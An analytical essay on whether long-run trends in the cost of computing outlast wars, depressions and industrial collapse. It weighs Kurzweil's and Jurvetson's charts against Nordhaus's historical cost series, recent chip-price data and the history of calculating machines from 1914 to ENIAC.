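# Wars, crises and collapse as threats to progress in computing

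## The claim that computing trends outlast wars, and what a halt would mean

In 1890 the United States used electromechanical machines to count its census. Since then the amount of calculation that a given sum of money buys has grown roughly exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor in each period. Methods of calculation have also improved, so many results now take far fewer steps. Forecasts of artificial intelligence often extend both trends for decades, which assumes that no war, depression or industrial collapse will break them. The usual defence of this assumption is that computing kept getting cheaper through two world wars, the Great Depression and the Cold War.

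The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known version of the claim that computing trends outlast wars. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000 in constant dollars. The machines span five technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he called the trend "a smooth progression for 110 years" and said "you don't see any evidence of impact" from either world war, the Depression or the Cold War.

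Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who has kept Kurzweil's chart up to date, put it more strongly. In *Transcending Moore's Law*, Jurvetson (2009) wrote that the world wars, the Depression and lesser slumps made no "meaningful change in the long-term trajectory of Moore's Law". He allowed that the sales, profits and survival of computer companies may swing wildly, and limited his claim to the long-run trend. He called that trend "exogenous to the economy", meaning that its causes lie outside it. In a talk at Stanford the same year, *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, he said there was "absolutely no coupling" between the trend and the economy. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), he advises businesses to plan on another 20 years of the same.

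Kurzweil's equations do not support calling progress in computing "exogenous". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the resources that people devote to computation. Computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W), and knowledge accumulates in proportion to the product of computing power and resources (dW/dt = c₂NV). Combining the equations shows that knowledge grows at the rate c₁c₂N. A depression that halved N would halve the rate of progress while it lasted, and a war that drove N to zero would stop progress. Under this model, computing would look independent of the economy only if past crises had not reduced the resources devoted to it. The model also cannot represent losses such as burnt factories or scattered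 engineers, because W never decreases.

In the same appendix, Kurzweil writes that after each recession the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without one. This is a stronger claim than saying that growth survives recessions, since it means that growth speeds up for a while and recovers the lost ground. He makes the claim about the economy as a whole, though readers could easily take it for one about computing.

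Philosophers and AI researchers writing about the same forecasts made more allowance for disaster. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined the argument that people will build machines of human-level intelligence, which will design more intelligent machines, and so on until machines far surpass us. He qualified each premise with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He wrote that a nuclear war might set back our technological capacity enormously. He could not rule out that global warfare would stop technological progress entirely before human-level AI arrived, but he thought it more likely that people would choose not to build such machines or would prevent others from building them.

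Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, so a war that set computing back ten years would not change his conclusion, though it would make a forecast that names a particular decade wrong.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeated the list, giving the example that self-destruction or a natural catastrophe might wipe out humanity. He agreed that disinclination was the most likely defeater, "but not very" likely, and assumed for the rest of the paper that no defeater occurs. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), named "societal collapse" as one of four "speed bumps" on the way to AI. The term is an odd one for a collapse because it suggests that progress would resume afterwards at its old speed, which is the point in dispute.

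### What the trends measure

People use "Moore's law" to refer to several quantities. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Jurvetson points out that Moore never gave the popular figure of 18 months, which is a blend of his two predictions. Kurzweil and Jurvetson instead chart *price-performance*, which is how much computation a fixed sum of money buys after inflation. Jurvetson also calls this Moore's law, which causes confusion. He expects "Moore's Law" to last another two decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, was calling it finished in 2021 and still does, according to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, but he and Jurvetson don't necessarily disagree about how much computation a dollar will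 buy.

A *hardware trend is* any long-run change in the speed, cost or total quantity of computing machinery. Price-performance, or computing power per dollar, is one example. A crisis can affect some hardware trends before others. If a war destroyed half the world's chip factories, the total quantity of new computing power would drop at once, but the best available price-performance might stay on trend until manufacturers failed to release a better machine.

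*Algorithmic progress* is the reduction in the computation needed to reach a given result as methods improve. Kurzweil's example is the fast Fourier transform, a quicker way of splitting a signal into its component frequencies. Halving the steps in a method saves as much time as doubling the speed of the machine. Algorithmic progress needs people, and machines to try ideas on, but not a new factory for each advance, so a disaster could slow progress in algorithms and in hardware by very different amounts.

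The speed of such a trend can be given as a *doubling time*, which is how long the quantity takes to double, or as a *logarithmic growth rate*, which is the yearly change in its natural logarithm. Dividing 69 by the doubling time in years gives the logarithmic rate in percent, so doubling every year is 69 percent a year, every two years is about 35, and every three years is 23. Logarithmic rates are convenient because the effects of independent improvements multiply, so their rates can be added. If hardware price-performance doubles every two years and better software halves the necessary computation every two years, each contributes about 35 percent a year. Together they make 69 percent, so what a user can get done for a dollar doubles every year. If a crisis stopped the hardware improvements but not the software ones, the growth rate would fall by half.

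### Pauses, setbacks and halts

People who say that a war would "stop" computing may mean different things. A *pause* is a period without progress, after which progress resumes at its old rate. *Slower growth* is continued progress at a reduced rate. A *setback* is a loss of existing abilities that people must then regain, as when the factories for the best chips are gone and only older kinds are available. A *halt* is an end to progress at the world frontier that lasts for decades or permanently.

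If price-performance doubles every two years, a ten-year pause eliminates five doublings and leaves it 32 times lower than it would have been (2⁵ = 32). If growth then resumes at its old rate, that gap remains, and every later milestone arrives ten years late. Ten years at half the growth rate would bring two and a half doublings instead of five, leaving price-performance lower by a factor of about 5.7 and delaying later milestones by five years.

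The lasting delay from a setback is the time it takes to return to the old peak. Suppose the best available machines fall to the standard of ten years earlier. If engineers still have the designs and the skills and restore the old standard in four years, the lasting delay is four years. If the skills are lost too and recovery takes twenty years, the delay is twenty years.

| Event (two-year doubling time) | Shortfall against the old path | Lasting delay |
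|---|---|---|
| Ten years at half the growth rate | about 5.7 times | 5 years |
| Ten-year pause | 32 times | 10 years |
| Setback, old peak regained after 4 years | 4 times | 4 years |
| Setback, old peak regained after 20 years | 1,024 times | 20 years |
| Halt | grows without limit | grows by a year every year |

All but the last row assume that growth returns to its old rate and never makes up the lost ground. If computing "snapped back", as Kurzweil says the economy does, the delays would shrink towards zero. The shortfalls also depend heavily on the doubling time. With a one-year doubling time, a ten-year pause leaves computing 1,024 times below its path, but the delay is ten years whatever the doubling time. Delay in years is therefore the fairer way to compare a crisis in the 1940s with one today.

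The effect of a loss also depends on where it falls. The *frontier* is the best machine or method that exists anywhere in the world at a given date, and Kurzweil's chart, like Jurvetson's, shows only the frontier. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), Jurvetson asks readers to imagine thousands of invisible dots below the line, including everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years. Intel lost the lead to Nvidia and the line kept rising. A country could lose its whole computer industry without affecting the line either, provided that somebody elsewhere was already building machines as good. A forecast of the world frontier might not change, even though the loss would be a disaster for the country's inhabitants. But where one country makes nearly all of the best machines, the loss of its industry is also the world's loss, at least until others learn to make them.

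### Why a straight line can hide a delay

On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Jurvetson's 2024 version covers an improvement of 10²¹ over 128 years, and each mark on its vertical axis is 100 times the one below, which gives ten and a half intervals from bottom to top. If the doubling time is two years, a complete four-year stop would lower every later point by a factor of four, which is less than a third of one interval. On a print 20 centimetres tall, the drop would be about six millimetres, and a single unusually good or badly priced machine could move a dot as far.

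People are also better at judging a line's slope than its height, and after a pause the line climbs as steeply as before, only shifted to the right. If the doubling time is two years except during a ten-year pause, a single straight line fitted to 128 years of data will put it at roughly 2.2 years. Without a separate estimate from before the pause, a reader would have no reason to doubt that figure.

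Readers of Jurvetson's pages have questioned the dates of some dots on his charts. Under *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), one reader argued that a dot had moved by about four years, roughly the length of the First World War, between Kurzweil's chart and the new one. The reply was that an overlay of the two charts had shown all the historical points lining up. Another reader asked why the 2023 chart put the analytical engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, at about 1898. Babbage's design dates from 1837, and the reader wondered whether the dot stood for Percy Ludgate's version of 1909. He thought either would probably fit the line. If a dot can move by a decade without making the line look less straight, the straight line is poor evidence that nothing delayed progress by a decade.

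A proper test would fit a trend to machines built before a crisis, extend it, and check whether machines built afterwards reach the predicted level. This requires a fair number of machines with known dates and prices from both before and after the crisis, but the chart covers little more than two decades before 1914. The test also needs a rule for choosing machines that does not depend on how well they fit the trend. Hutter, who is otherwise sympathetic to Kurzweil's conclusions, warned about "data selection" in his plots and credited the point to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, could not find the sources behind a later version of the chart. They assembled an inflation-adjusted series from other data and found that computation per dollar was still growing exponentially, which supports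 Kurzweil's claim for recent decades.

Anyone testing whether a computing trend outlasts wars also has to choose the measure in advance, because picking one already known to have kept growing guarantees the answer. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, grew exponentially only until 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book had projected its growth to 2016. The trend in price-performance continued, though, because manufacturers put several processors on one chip.

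Kurzweil has one good answer to the charge of fitting a curve to the past. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he began projecting the curve forward in 1981, and that 36 years later computing was "exactly where it should be". A successful forecast is better evidence than a fit to past data. But those 36 years included no world war and no depression on the scale of the 1930s, so the forecast's success is evidence that the trend is durable in fairly ordinary times. The evidence that it outlasts wars still comes from the first half of the chart.

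Kurzweil estimates that the price-performance of computing doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Because the growth rate was changing, it is hard to say where computing "should" have been in 1946. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, found a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, or a doubling time of about four years before 1940 and two years after. He dates the acceleration to the electronic computers of the war years, and the economist William Nordhaus also reports "a major break in the trend around World War II". On their figures, the war made the long-term trajectory steeper.

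## The cost of computing since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) is the longest careful record of the cost of computing, starting with clerks adding columns of figures by hand. It covers the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from the abacus and the desk calculator to the personal computers of 2006. For each device, Nordhaus estimated the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard amount of calculation. Price-performance is the inverse of this cost, so it doubles when the cost halves. Nordhaus also published the statistical error of his growth rates, which readers can use to calculate how long a wartime delay would have to be to show up in the data.

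### How Nordhaus built the series

Nordhaus's index assigns one unit of computing power to a person who, by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. For early machines, he could use tests like one from 1909 by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk took nine minutes to list and add figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs calculator.

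No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer. For machines up to about 1944, Nordhaus used the time they took to add, because virtually all commercial machines did nothing else. For machines from then until the 1970s, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which combines a computer's memory, the length of the numbers it handles, and the time it spends on calculation and on input and output. For later machines he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs. One popular set includes chess, image recognition and weather simulations. He linked these measures by using machines with known scores on one scale to set the level of the next.

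A chain like this can drift because small errors at each link compound. To check it, Nordhaus had his colleague Ray Fair run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. In this test the Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, while the figure from the chained index was 410 billion. That 15 percent gap is very small for a rise of this size. But the check covers only arithmetic, and benchmarks that test more than arithmetic can disagree badly. Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese compared two of them on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months. One showed performance per dollar improving by 24 percent a year and the other by 38 percent, and the suppliers could not explain the difference.

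To turn speed into cost, Nordhaus assumed that each year a machine's owner pays 10 percent of its value in interest, loses another 10 percent to depreciation, and uses it for 2,000 hours. A $2,000 machine therefore costs 20 cents an hour, plus running costs. Dividing the total hourly cost by the machine's speed gives the cost of a calculation.

Nordhaus regarded all his estimates for the years before 1945 as "subject to large errors". He and Weese found records of 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates of an early machine's performance differ by as much as a factor of three. Many of the early calculators could not multiply, so he assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition.

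### A flat line until 1945, then a steep one

Between 1850 and 2006 the real cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, or 19 percent a year on average. (All yearly rates here are logarithmic unless the text gives a multiple.) Hardly any decade looked like that average. Nordhaus fitted a line that could bend in 1945 and every ten years afterwards:

ln(cost) = a + b₀ × year + b₁ × max(0, year − 1945) + b₂ × max(0, year − 1955) + …

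The slope before 1945 is b₀, the slope in the next decade is b₀ + b₁, and so on. He estimated b₀ at −0.006 and b₁ at −0.445, which add up to a fall of 45 percent a year after the war.

| Period | Fall in real cost, percent a year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | about 115 years |
| 1945–55 | 45 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 43 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36 | 1.9 years |
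| 1975–85 | 22 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 14 months |

The standard error on the first figure is one percentage point, so the data before 1945 are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.6 percent a year to a rise of 1.4 percent, and Nordhaus could not distinguish the trend from zero.

Computing did get cheaper before the Second World War. Nordhaus compared the typical device of each period instead of fitting a line, and found that the cost of a million units of computing power fell from $458 for hand calculation to $92 for the machines of 1900–39. In *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of the study, Nordhaus (2001) estimated the whole gain in the century before the war at "perhaps a factor of ten" and thought that computing had improved about as fast as the rest of the economy.

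The number of machines grew much faster than their price-performance. Fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the industry took off in the 1870s, and manufacturers built about 780,000 between 1911 and 1920. A chart of total computing power would show a boom across the First World War, although computing costs in Nordhaus's data barely changed.

If the cost of calculation was barely falling before 1945, there was hardly an exponential trend for the First World War and the Depression to interrupt. This weakens the claim that the trend came through both unharmed.

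To date the break, Nordhaus used a Chow test, which checks whether separate trends before and after a given year fit the data better than a single trend. The best-fitting year was 1944, when wartime projects were building the first electronic computers, but the test could not clearly distinguish it from nearby years.

The slow decade after 1975 is harder to explain. It began soon after the oil shock of 1973, but Nordhaus did not attribute it to the shock. His two methods placed the slowdown in somewhat different years, and he left its timing and cause open. The next decade was the fastest of all. From 1975 to 1995 the cost of computing fell by an average of 48 percent a year, faster than in the decade before the slowdown, so the slowdown is hard to see on a chart of the whole century.

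Nordhaus also remarked that the gains in the last three decades of his series came in a fairly stable industry, in "the world's most stable country", while computer design stayed largely the same. The period of fastest progress is therefore evidence of how computing advances under unusually good conditions.

### Why Kurzweil's curve rises earlier

Kurzweil's estimate for the early twentieth century, a doubling of price-performance every three years, amounts to 23 percent a year. That is far outside the range that Nordhaus's data allow. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil wrote down the curve that he had fitted, where S is calculations per second per $1,000:

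log₁₀ S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

The growth rate in this formula increases over time, with the doubling time falling from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.4 years in 1945 and 1.2 years in 2000. Between 1900 and 1940, price-performance rises about 6,000-fold in the formula but only about 27 percent on Nordhaus's fitted line. Moravec's estimate of a thousandfold rise is much closer to Kurzweil's.

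Part of the disagreement arises because Kurzweil's formula has to accelerate smoothly, so fitting it to a sudden jump in the 1940s spreads the jump over the decades on either side. Such a curve cannot show a break or a pause. But smoothing alone does not reconcile the two sets of figures. If cost followed Nordhaus's rates from 1910 to 1950, staying almost flat for 35 years and then falling steeply for five, the average change would be about 6 percent a year. At that rate, computing per dollar doubles every 11 years rather than every three.

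The choice of machines probably explains more. Kurzweil selected 49 notable machines, whereas Nordhaus included every device for which he could find a minimal set of figures, and used human clerks as the baseline. The best machines can improve quickly while ordinary office machines do not. Nordhaus recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a Japanese abacus champion and the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. The abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, compared with 120 for the calculator operator, and won four of the five events. The United States already had an electronic computer by then, but someone who needed a column of figures added in an office was not much better off than a generation earlier.

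Estimates of progress also depend on the measure used. The typical computing device of the 1940s was about 94 times as fast as that of 1900–39, but the cost of a unit of computing power fell only by a factor of 3.6, because the new machines were so expensive. Kurzweil measures calculations per second per $1,000 of machine price. Nordhaus also includes running costs, which were a substantial part of the total for many computers.

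Critics of Kurzweil's data have asked where the dots come from and whether he picked the ones that fit. On the first question, he published a source list for *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the chart in his 2005 book. It has 16 entries, among them online chronologies, a magazine's anniversary feature, popular histories of the computer and Moravec's own list of machines. The list does not match each figure to its source, so a reader who doubts one dot has to search all 16. Nordhaus put his figures and calculations in a public spreadsheet and marked on his charts which estimates he trusted. His series is crude, but this makes it the better one to rely on for the years before 1945.

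Kurzweil answers the charge of selection by pointing to the success of his forecasts since 1981, but computing has recently fallen behind his projection. Under the published formula, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. The leading AI chip that year, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI. The research group Epoch AI puts its price at about $25,000, so $1,000 bought 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, 250 times less than forecast. Gaming chips offered more arithmetic per dollar, but nowhere near 250 times more. Computing has kept getting cheaper, but the rate of improvement has not accelerated as the formula requires.

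### The price of computing since 2000

Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022. It matches benchmark scores to the prices of individual processor chips, whereas Nordhaus priced whole computers, so the two series do not join exactly. The paper's published rates are in base-10 logarithms and are multiplied by 2.3 here to put them on Nordhaus's scale.

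For CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, the cost of computation fell by 45 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 21 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, and only 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. The time it took to halve rose from a year and a half to more than 20 years. For GPUs, the graphics processors that run much of modern AI, the cost fell by 33 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 19 percent a year afterwards, when it halved every 3.7 years.

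The 3 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages four benchmarks that, after 2015, disagreed on whether cost was rising or falling. Cost fell by 12 percent a year when Coyle and Hampton measured how many whole-number tasks a chip could complete in a given time, but rose by 14 percent a year when they measured how fast it could finish a single task in floating-point arithmetic, which scientific programs use. Having many processors working side by side improves a chip's result much more on the first measure than on the second.

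The combined cost of the two kinds of chip depends on how much of the world's computing ran on GPUs. Nobody had good figures for that share, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If the share was 1 percent in 2006 and grew by 10 percent each year, the combined cost fell by about 4 percent a year after 2015. If the share grew by 30 percent each year, the cost fell by 19 percent a year. Someone using the data correctly could therefore conclude either that progress nearly stopped after 2015 or that it continued at a respectable rate.

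One cause of this slowdown was heat. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power for the same area of chip, but then that stopped working. No war or depression caused the slowdown. Coyle and Hampton allow that the pandemic and the chip shortage may have made it worse after 2020, but it had started years earlier. People can easily blame a slowdown like this on a crisis that arrives while it is under way.

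More recent figures for AI hardware fall in the same range as those for GPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assembled data on more than 500 of these systems, the largest of which contain over 100,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading systems has doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months. Performance therefore rises about 2.5-fold a year and cost about 1.9-fold, so computing per dollar grows by about 33 percent a year and doubles in about 2.4 years. Comparing single chips gives a somewhat lower rate. In Epoch AI's sales data, an Nvidia H100 counts as about 3.2 A100s, the company's previous leading chip, and costs about twice as much as one. The H100 therefore offered some 50 percent more computing per dollar than the A100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of roughly 20 percent a year.

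These are rates for what buyers pay, and they can differ a good deal from what the technology makes possible. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) describes a market where a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and demand still outstrips supply. Sellers in such a market can charge for scarcity. In early 2024 AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, was selling its MI300X for about $12,500 by Epoch AI's estimate. It had a third more computing power than an H100 at half the price, which makes 2.6 times as much per dollar. At the current rate of progress, 2.6 times is more than three years' worth of improvement, and here it separates two chips on sale in the same quarter. (The comparison is of rated computing power. Buyers also care about software and networking, where Nvidia was ahead.)

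### How much computing power the world buys

Total new computing power has grown much faster than price-performance. Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 92 percent a year on the logarithmic scale. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, was not yet in the sales figures.

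Epoch AI's series is short and covers only five chip designers, with figures for Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. One supplier can noticeably change the world total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, contributed to growth by doubling its shipments of them in a single quarter.

Raw computing power is also an imperfect guide to what the chips can do. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The two differ because raw speed leaves out much of what makes the newer chips better at running agents.

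Most of the growth in computing power sold comes from increased spending. If price-performance improves by about 28 percent a year, that accounts for less than a third of the 92 percent. The remaining 64 percent or so, close to a doubling every year, comes from buyers paying for more chips. The split is rough because the two estimates cover different sets of machines, but it matters a lot for the effects of a crisis. If a financial crash froze spending on AI chips at its present level without harming factories or engineers, the computing power sold would keep growing, but its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to nearly two and a half years.

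### How long a pause would have to be to show

If the First World War had stopped all improvement in calculating machines for four years, a calculation in 1918 would have cost about 2.4 percent more than it otherwise would at Nordhaus's rate of improvement for the period, or 2.5 times as much at Kurzweil's. Estimates of a single early machine's performance vary by up to a factor of three, so even the larger effect could be hidden by the error. There are also too few machines to average out the errors, with only 12 reasonably reliable ones from some ninety years, or about one every seven or eight years.

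The data after 1945 are much better. A complete four-year stop in the 1950s would have left costs about six times higher than the trend, and the data include scores of machines that would show the gap. Slower and longer disruptions are still difficult to detect. If the cost of computing had kept falling after 1975 at the rate of the previous decade, it would have been about a quarter of its actual level by 1985. This means the industry lost about four years of progress in ten. Yet in a regression with 235 observations, the change of slope in 1975 is only 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

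A four-year pause around 1916 or 1932 would have involved far fewer machines, with far worse records, and much less progress would have been lost. Neither Nordhaus's regression nor Kurzweil's curve could have detected such a pause, so evidence for or against one has to come from the histories of the companies and laboratories that were building the machines.

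## Two world wars and a depression, 1914 to 1945

Production counts, company accounts and the fates of individual machines show who went on building through each crisis and who had to stop.

### The First World War

In the United States, the First World War came during a boom in office machinery. Nordhaus counts about 6,700 calculating devices made in the 1890s, 120,000 in 1901–10 and 780,000 in 1911–20. Output per decade grew 18-fold and then six-and-a-half-fold. No industry can keep growing 18-fold every decade, so the war isn't needed to explain the slower growth after 1910.

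Totals for whole decades can hide short-term changes, though. More than half of the years 1911–20 were peaceful, and a collapse in 1915 followed by a rush of orders in 1919 could have produced the same total of 780,000. The count also combines all countries. Burroughs and most other large manufacturers were American, the United States stayed out of the war until April 1917, and no fighting came near their factories.

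Punched-card machines did well too. The tabulator that Herman Hollerith designed for the 1890 census read holes in cards and counted the people in each category. In a government test in 1889 it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, but it could not subtract, multiply or divide. By 1914 Hollerith's business belonged to the Computing-Tabulating-Recording Company, which renamed itself IBM in 1924. The company's revenue rose from about $4 million in 1914 to about $9 million in 1918. American consumer prices rose by half in those years, so revenue grew by about half in real terms. Some of that growth came from the scales and time clocks the company also sold.

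Firms closer to the fighting fared worse. Willgodt Odhner, a Swedish engineer in St Petersburg, had designed one of the two main types of calculator in the 1870s. The Russian Revolution put an end to his family's factory there. His heirs started again in Sweden, German firms were already making machines of the same design, and Soviet factories later made their own version. Russia lost a leading manufacturer, but customers in London or New York could still buy the machine. In Germany, the inflation of the early 1920s left Hollerith's licensee, Dehomag, unable to pay the royalties it owed in dollars, and the American company took over most of its shares.

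The First World War created new demand for calculation, much of it for gunnery. Navies installed mechanical computers that predicted where a moving ship would be when a shell landed. At the US Army's proving ground in Aberdeen, Maryland, mathematicians organised teams of human computers to prepare firing tables, which gunners use to aim at a given range. This work had little effect on the price of an office calculator, but it gave the Army a standing need for faster arithmetic, and a quarter of a century later the Army paid for ENIAC to meet that need.

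The best candidate for an important advance delayed by the First World War is the programmable mechanical computer that the Irish accountant Percy Ludgate described in 1909. Ludgate spent part of the war helping to organise the supply of oats for cavalry horses, and he died in 1922 without having built his machine. But nobody had offered to pay for it in the five years before the war, so the war may not be why it was never built.

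### The Depression

IBM came through the Depression with little damage. Its revenue slipped from about $19 million in 1931 to about $17 million in 1933, but prices were falling too, so it hardly fell in real terms. IBM rented out its tabulators and sold customers the cards they used, so money came in even when customers weren't ordering new equipment. Burroughs sold its adding machines outright, and businesses in trouble could put off replacing them for a few years. Its revenue was about $32 million in both 1928 and 1939, but fell sharply in between. Over the same eleven years, IBM's revenue doubled to nearly $40 million.

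Thomas Watson, who ran IBM, kept its factories going through the Depression and stockpiled what he could not rent out. IBM also kept spending on research. It opened a new laboratory in Endicott, New York, in 1933, and in the first half of the decade it brought out punched-card machines that could multiply and others that could print letters as well as numbers. Burroughs stayed with keyboard machines for bookkeeping.

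This could have ruined the company, but the Social Security Act of 1935 required the federal government to record the earnings of some 26 million workers, and IBM won the contract for the machines. It developed the collator for the job, which merged two sorted decks of cards into one. Other New Deal programmes created more paperwork for the government and employers. Much of the demand for IBM's machines in the second half of the 1930s therefore came from the political response to the Depression. If the government had responded only with cuts, Watson would have been left with warehouses full of tabulators. This is hard to reconcile with Jurvetson's description of the computing trend as "exogenous to the economy".

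Vannevar Bush, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), completed the most admired calculating machine of the 1930s, the differential analyzer, in 1931. It used turning shafts instead of digits to solve differential equations, which describe how quantities such as an artillery shell's speed change from moment to moment. It had six integrators, each a small wheel resting on the face of a disc. When the disc turns through a small angle dx with the wheel at a distance y from the disc's centre, the wheel turns by an amount proportional to y × dx. As the disc keeps turning and y changes, the wheel's total rotation is proportional to the integral ∫ y dx. The operator connected the integrators with shafts and gears so that the output of one drove the input of another, as the equation required.

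A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute the path of a shell with a 60-second flight. A differential analyzer needed about 15 minutes, an 80-fold gain in speed made during the worst years of the Depression on a problem that mattered to funders. The later trend in computing grew out of digital machines, and this gain barely appears in the long-run cost series because the analyzer could not add a column of figures and its accuracy depended on how precisely its metal parts were cut.

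The economic historian Alexander Field argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that American technology advanced quickly through the Depression. He measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Its growth is a rough gauge of technical progress, but productivity also falls in a slump because plants stand idle. Field therefore compared 1929 with 1941, when unemployment was down to about 10 percent, rather than 1937, when it was above 14 percent. In the private non-farm economy, productivity grew by 2.31 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, against 2.02 percent in the 1920s and 1.29 percent from 1941 to 1948. Rearmament had begun by 1941, but that year accounted for only 2.5 percent of American military spending in 1941–45, too little for industry to have learned much from war production.

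Field's figures on research are more relevant to computing. American companies founded an average of 66 research laboratories a year from 1919 to 1928 and 73 a year from 1929 to 1936. The number of research scientists and engineers in industry rose by 73 percent between 1929 and 1933, while other employment collapsed. It then rose from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, dispute Field's ranking of the 1930s as first for technical progress. The older data he used made too little allowance for better-educated workers, so some of what looked like technical progress was an improvement in the workforce. Their corrected estimate of technical progress for 1929–41 is 1.86 percent a year, behind 1.98 percent for 1948–60 and 2.21 percent for 1960–73. This puts the 1930s third, but progress was still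 rapid for a period of mass unemployment.

Neither study shows that calculators improved. Field's leading examples are chemicals, electric power, railways and roads, and the cost of calculation was close to flat in Nordhaus's figures. The Depression is also a weaker test of the computing trend than it seems, because progress in Kurzweil's equations slows when people devote fewer resources to it, and the resources devoted to American industrial research grew. The 1930s show that a very deep slump need not cut research, but they provide little evidence about what happens to computing when a slump does cut it.

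### Machines built for the war

The British Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers built Colossus to help break the cipher that protected the German high command's teleprinter messages. The German machine scrambled each message by combining it with a stream of characters from a set of twelve wheels, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park needed to know where the wheels had started. Colossus read the intercepted message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second. For each starting position it tested, it generated the wheel patterns electronically, combined them with the message, and counted how often a certain result appeared. Characters in real language are less evenly distributed than random ones, so a correct guess produced an unusually high or low count. The first Colossus, with about 1,600 vacuum tubes, was in use early in 1944, and by the end of the war there were ten.

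The British government paid for Colossus and kept it secret until the 1970s. After the war it had most of the machines broken up, and Flowers burned his drawings on orders. He later recalled asking the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine. The bank turned him down because it did not believe the machine could work, and he was not allowed to say he had already built several. Knowledge from the project reached civilian life through the people who had worked on it. The mathematician Max Newman, whose section at Bletchley had used Colossus, set up a computing laboratory at Manchester, where engineers ran the first program stored in a computer's own electronic memory in June 1948.

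The US Army paid for ENIAC to speed up the calculation of firing tables, but the machine was not working until the end of 1945, after Japan had surrendered. New guns and shells needed new tables, each table required thousands of trajectory calculations, and by 1943 the Army's human computers and differential analyzers had fallen far behind. The Army's Ordnance Department gave a contract to the University of Pennsylvania, where John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert designed an electronic machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes. It cost just under $500,000, could do 5,000 additions a second, and calculated a 60-second trajectory in about 30 seconds. Its first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

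ENIAC's ideas spread quickly because the Army did not keep them secret. While the machine was still under construction, its designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, worked with the mathematician John von Neumann to design a successor that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data, so that a user could change the program without rewiring the machine. Von Neumann's report on the design circulated from June 1945, and in 1946 the University of Pennsylvania taught a summer course on the subject. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge attended and had a computer of this kind running there by 1949. Eckert and Mauchly started a company, and its first UNIVAC went to the Census Bureau in 1951.

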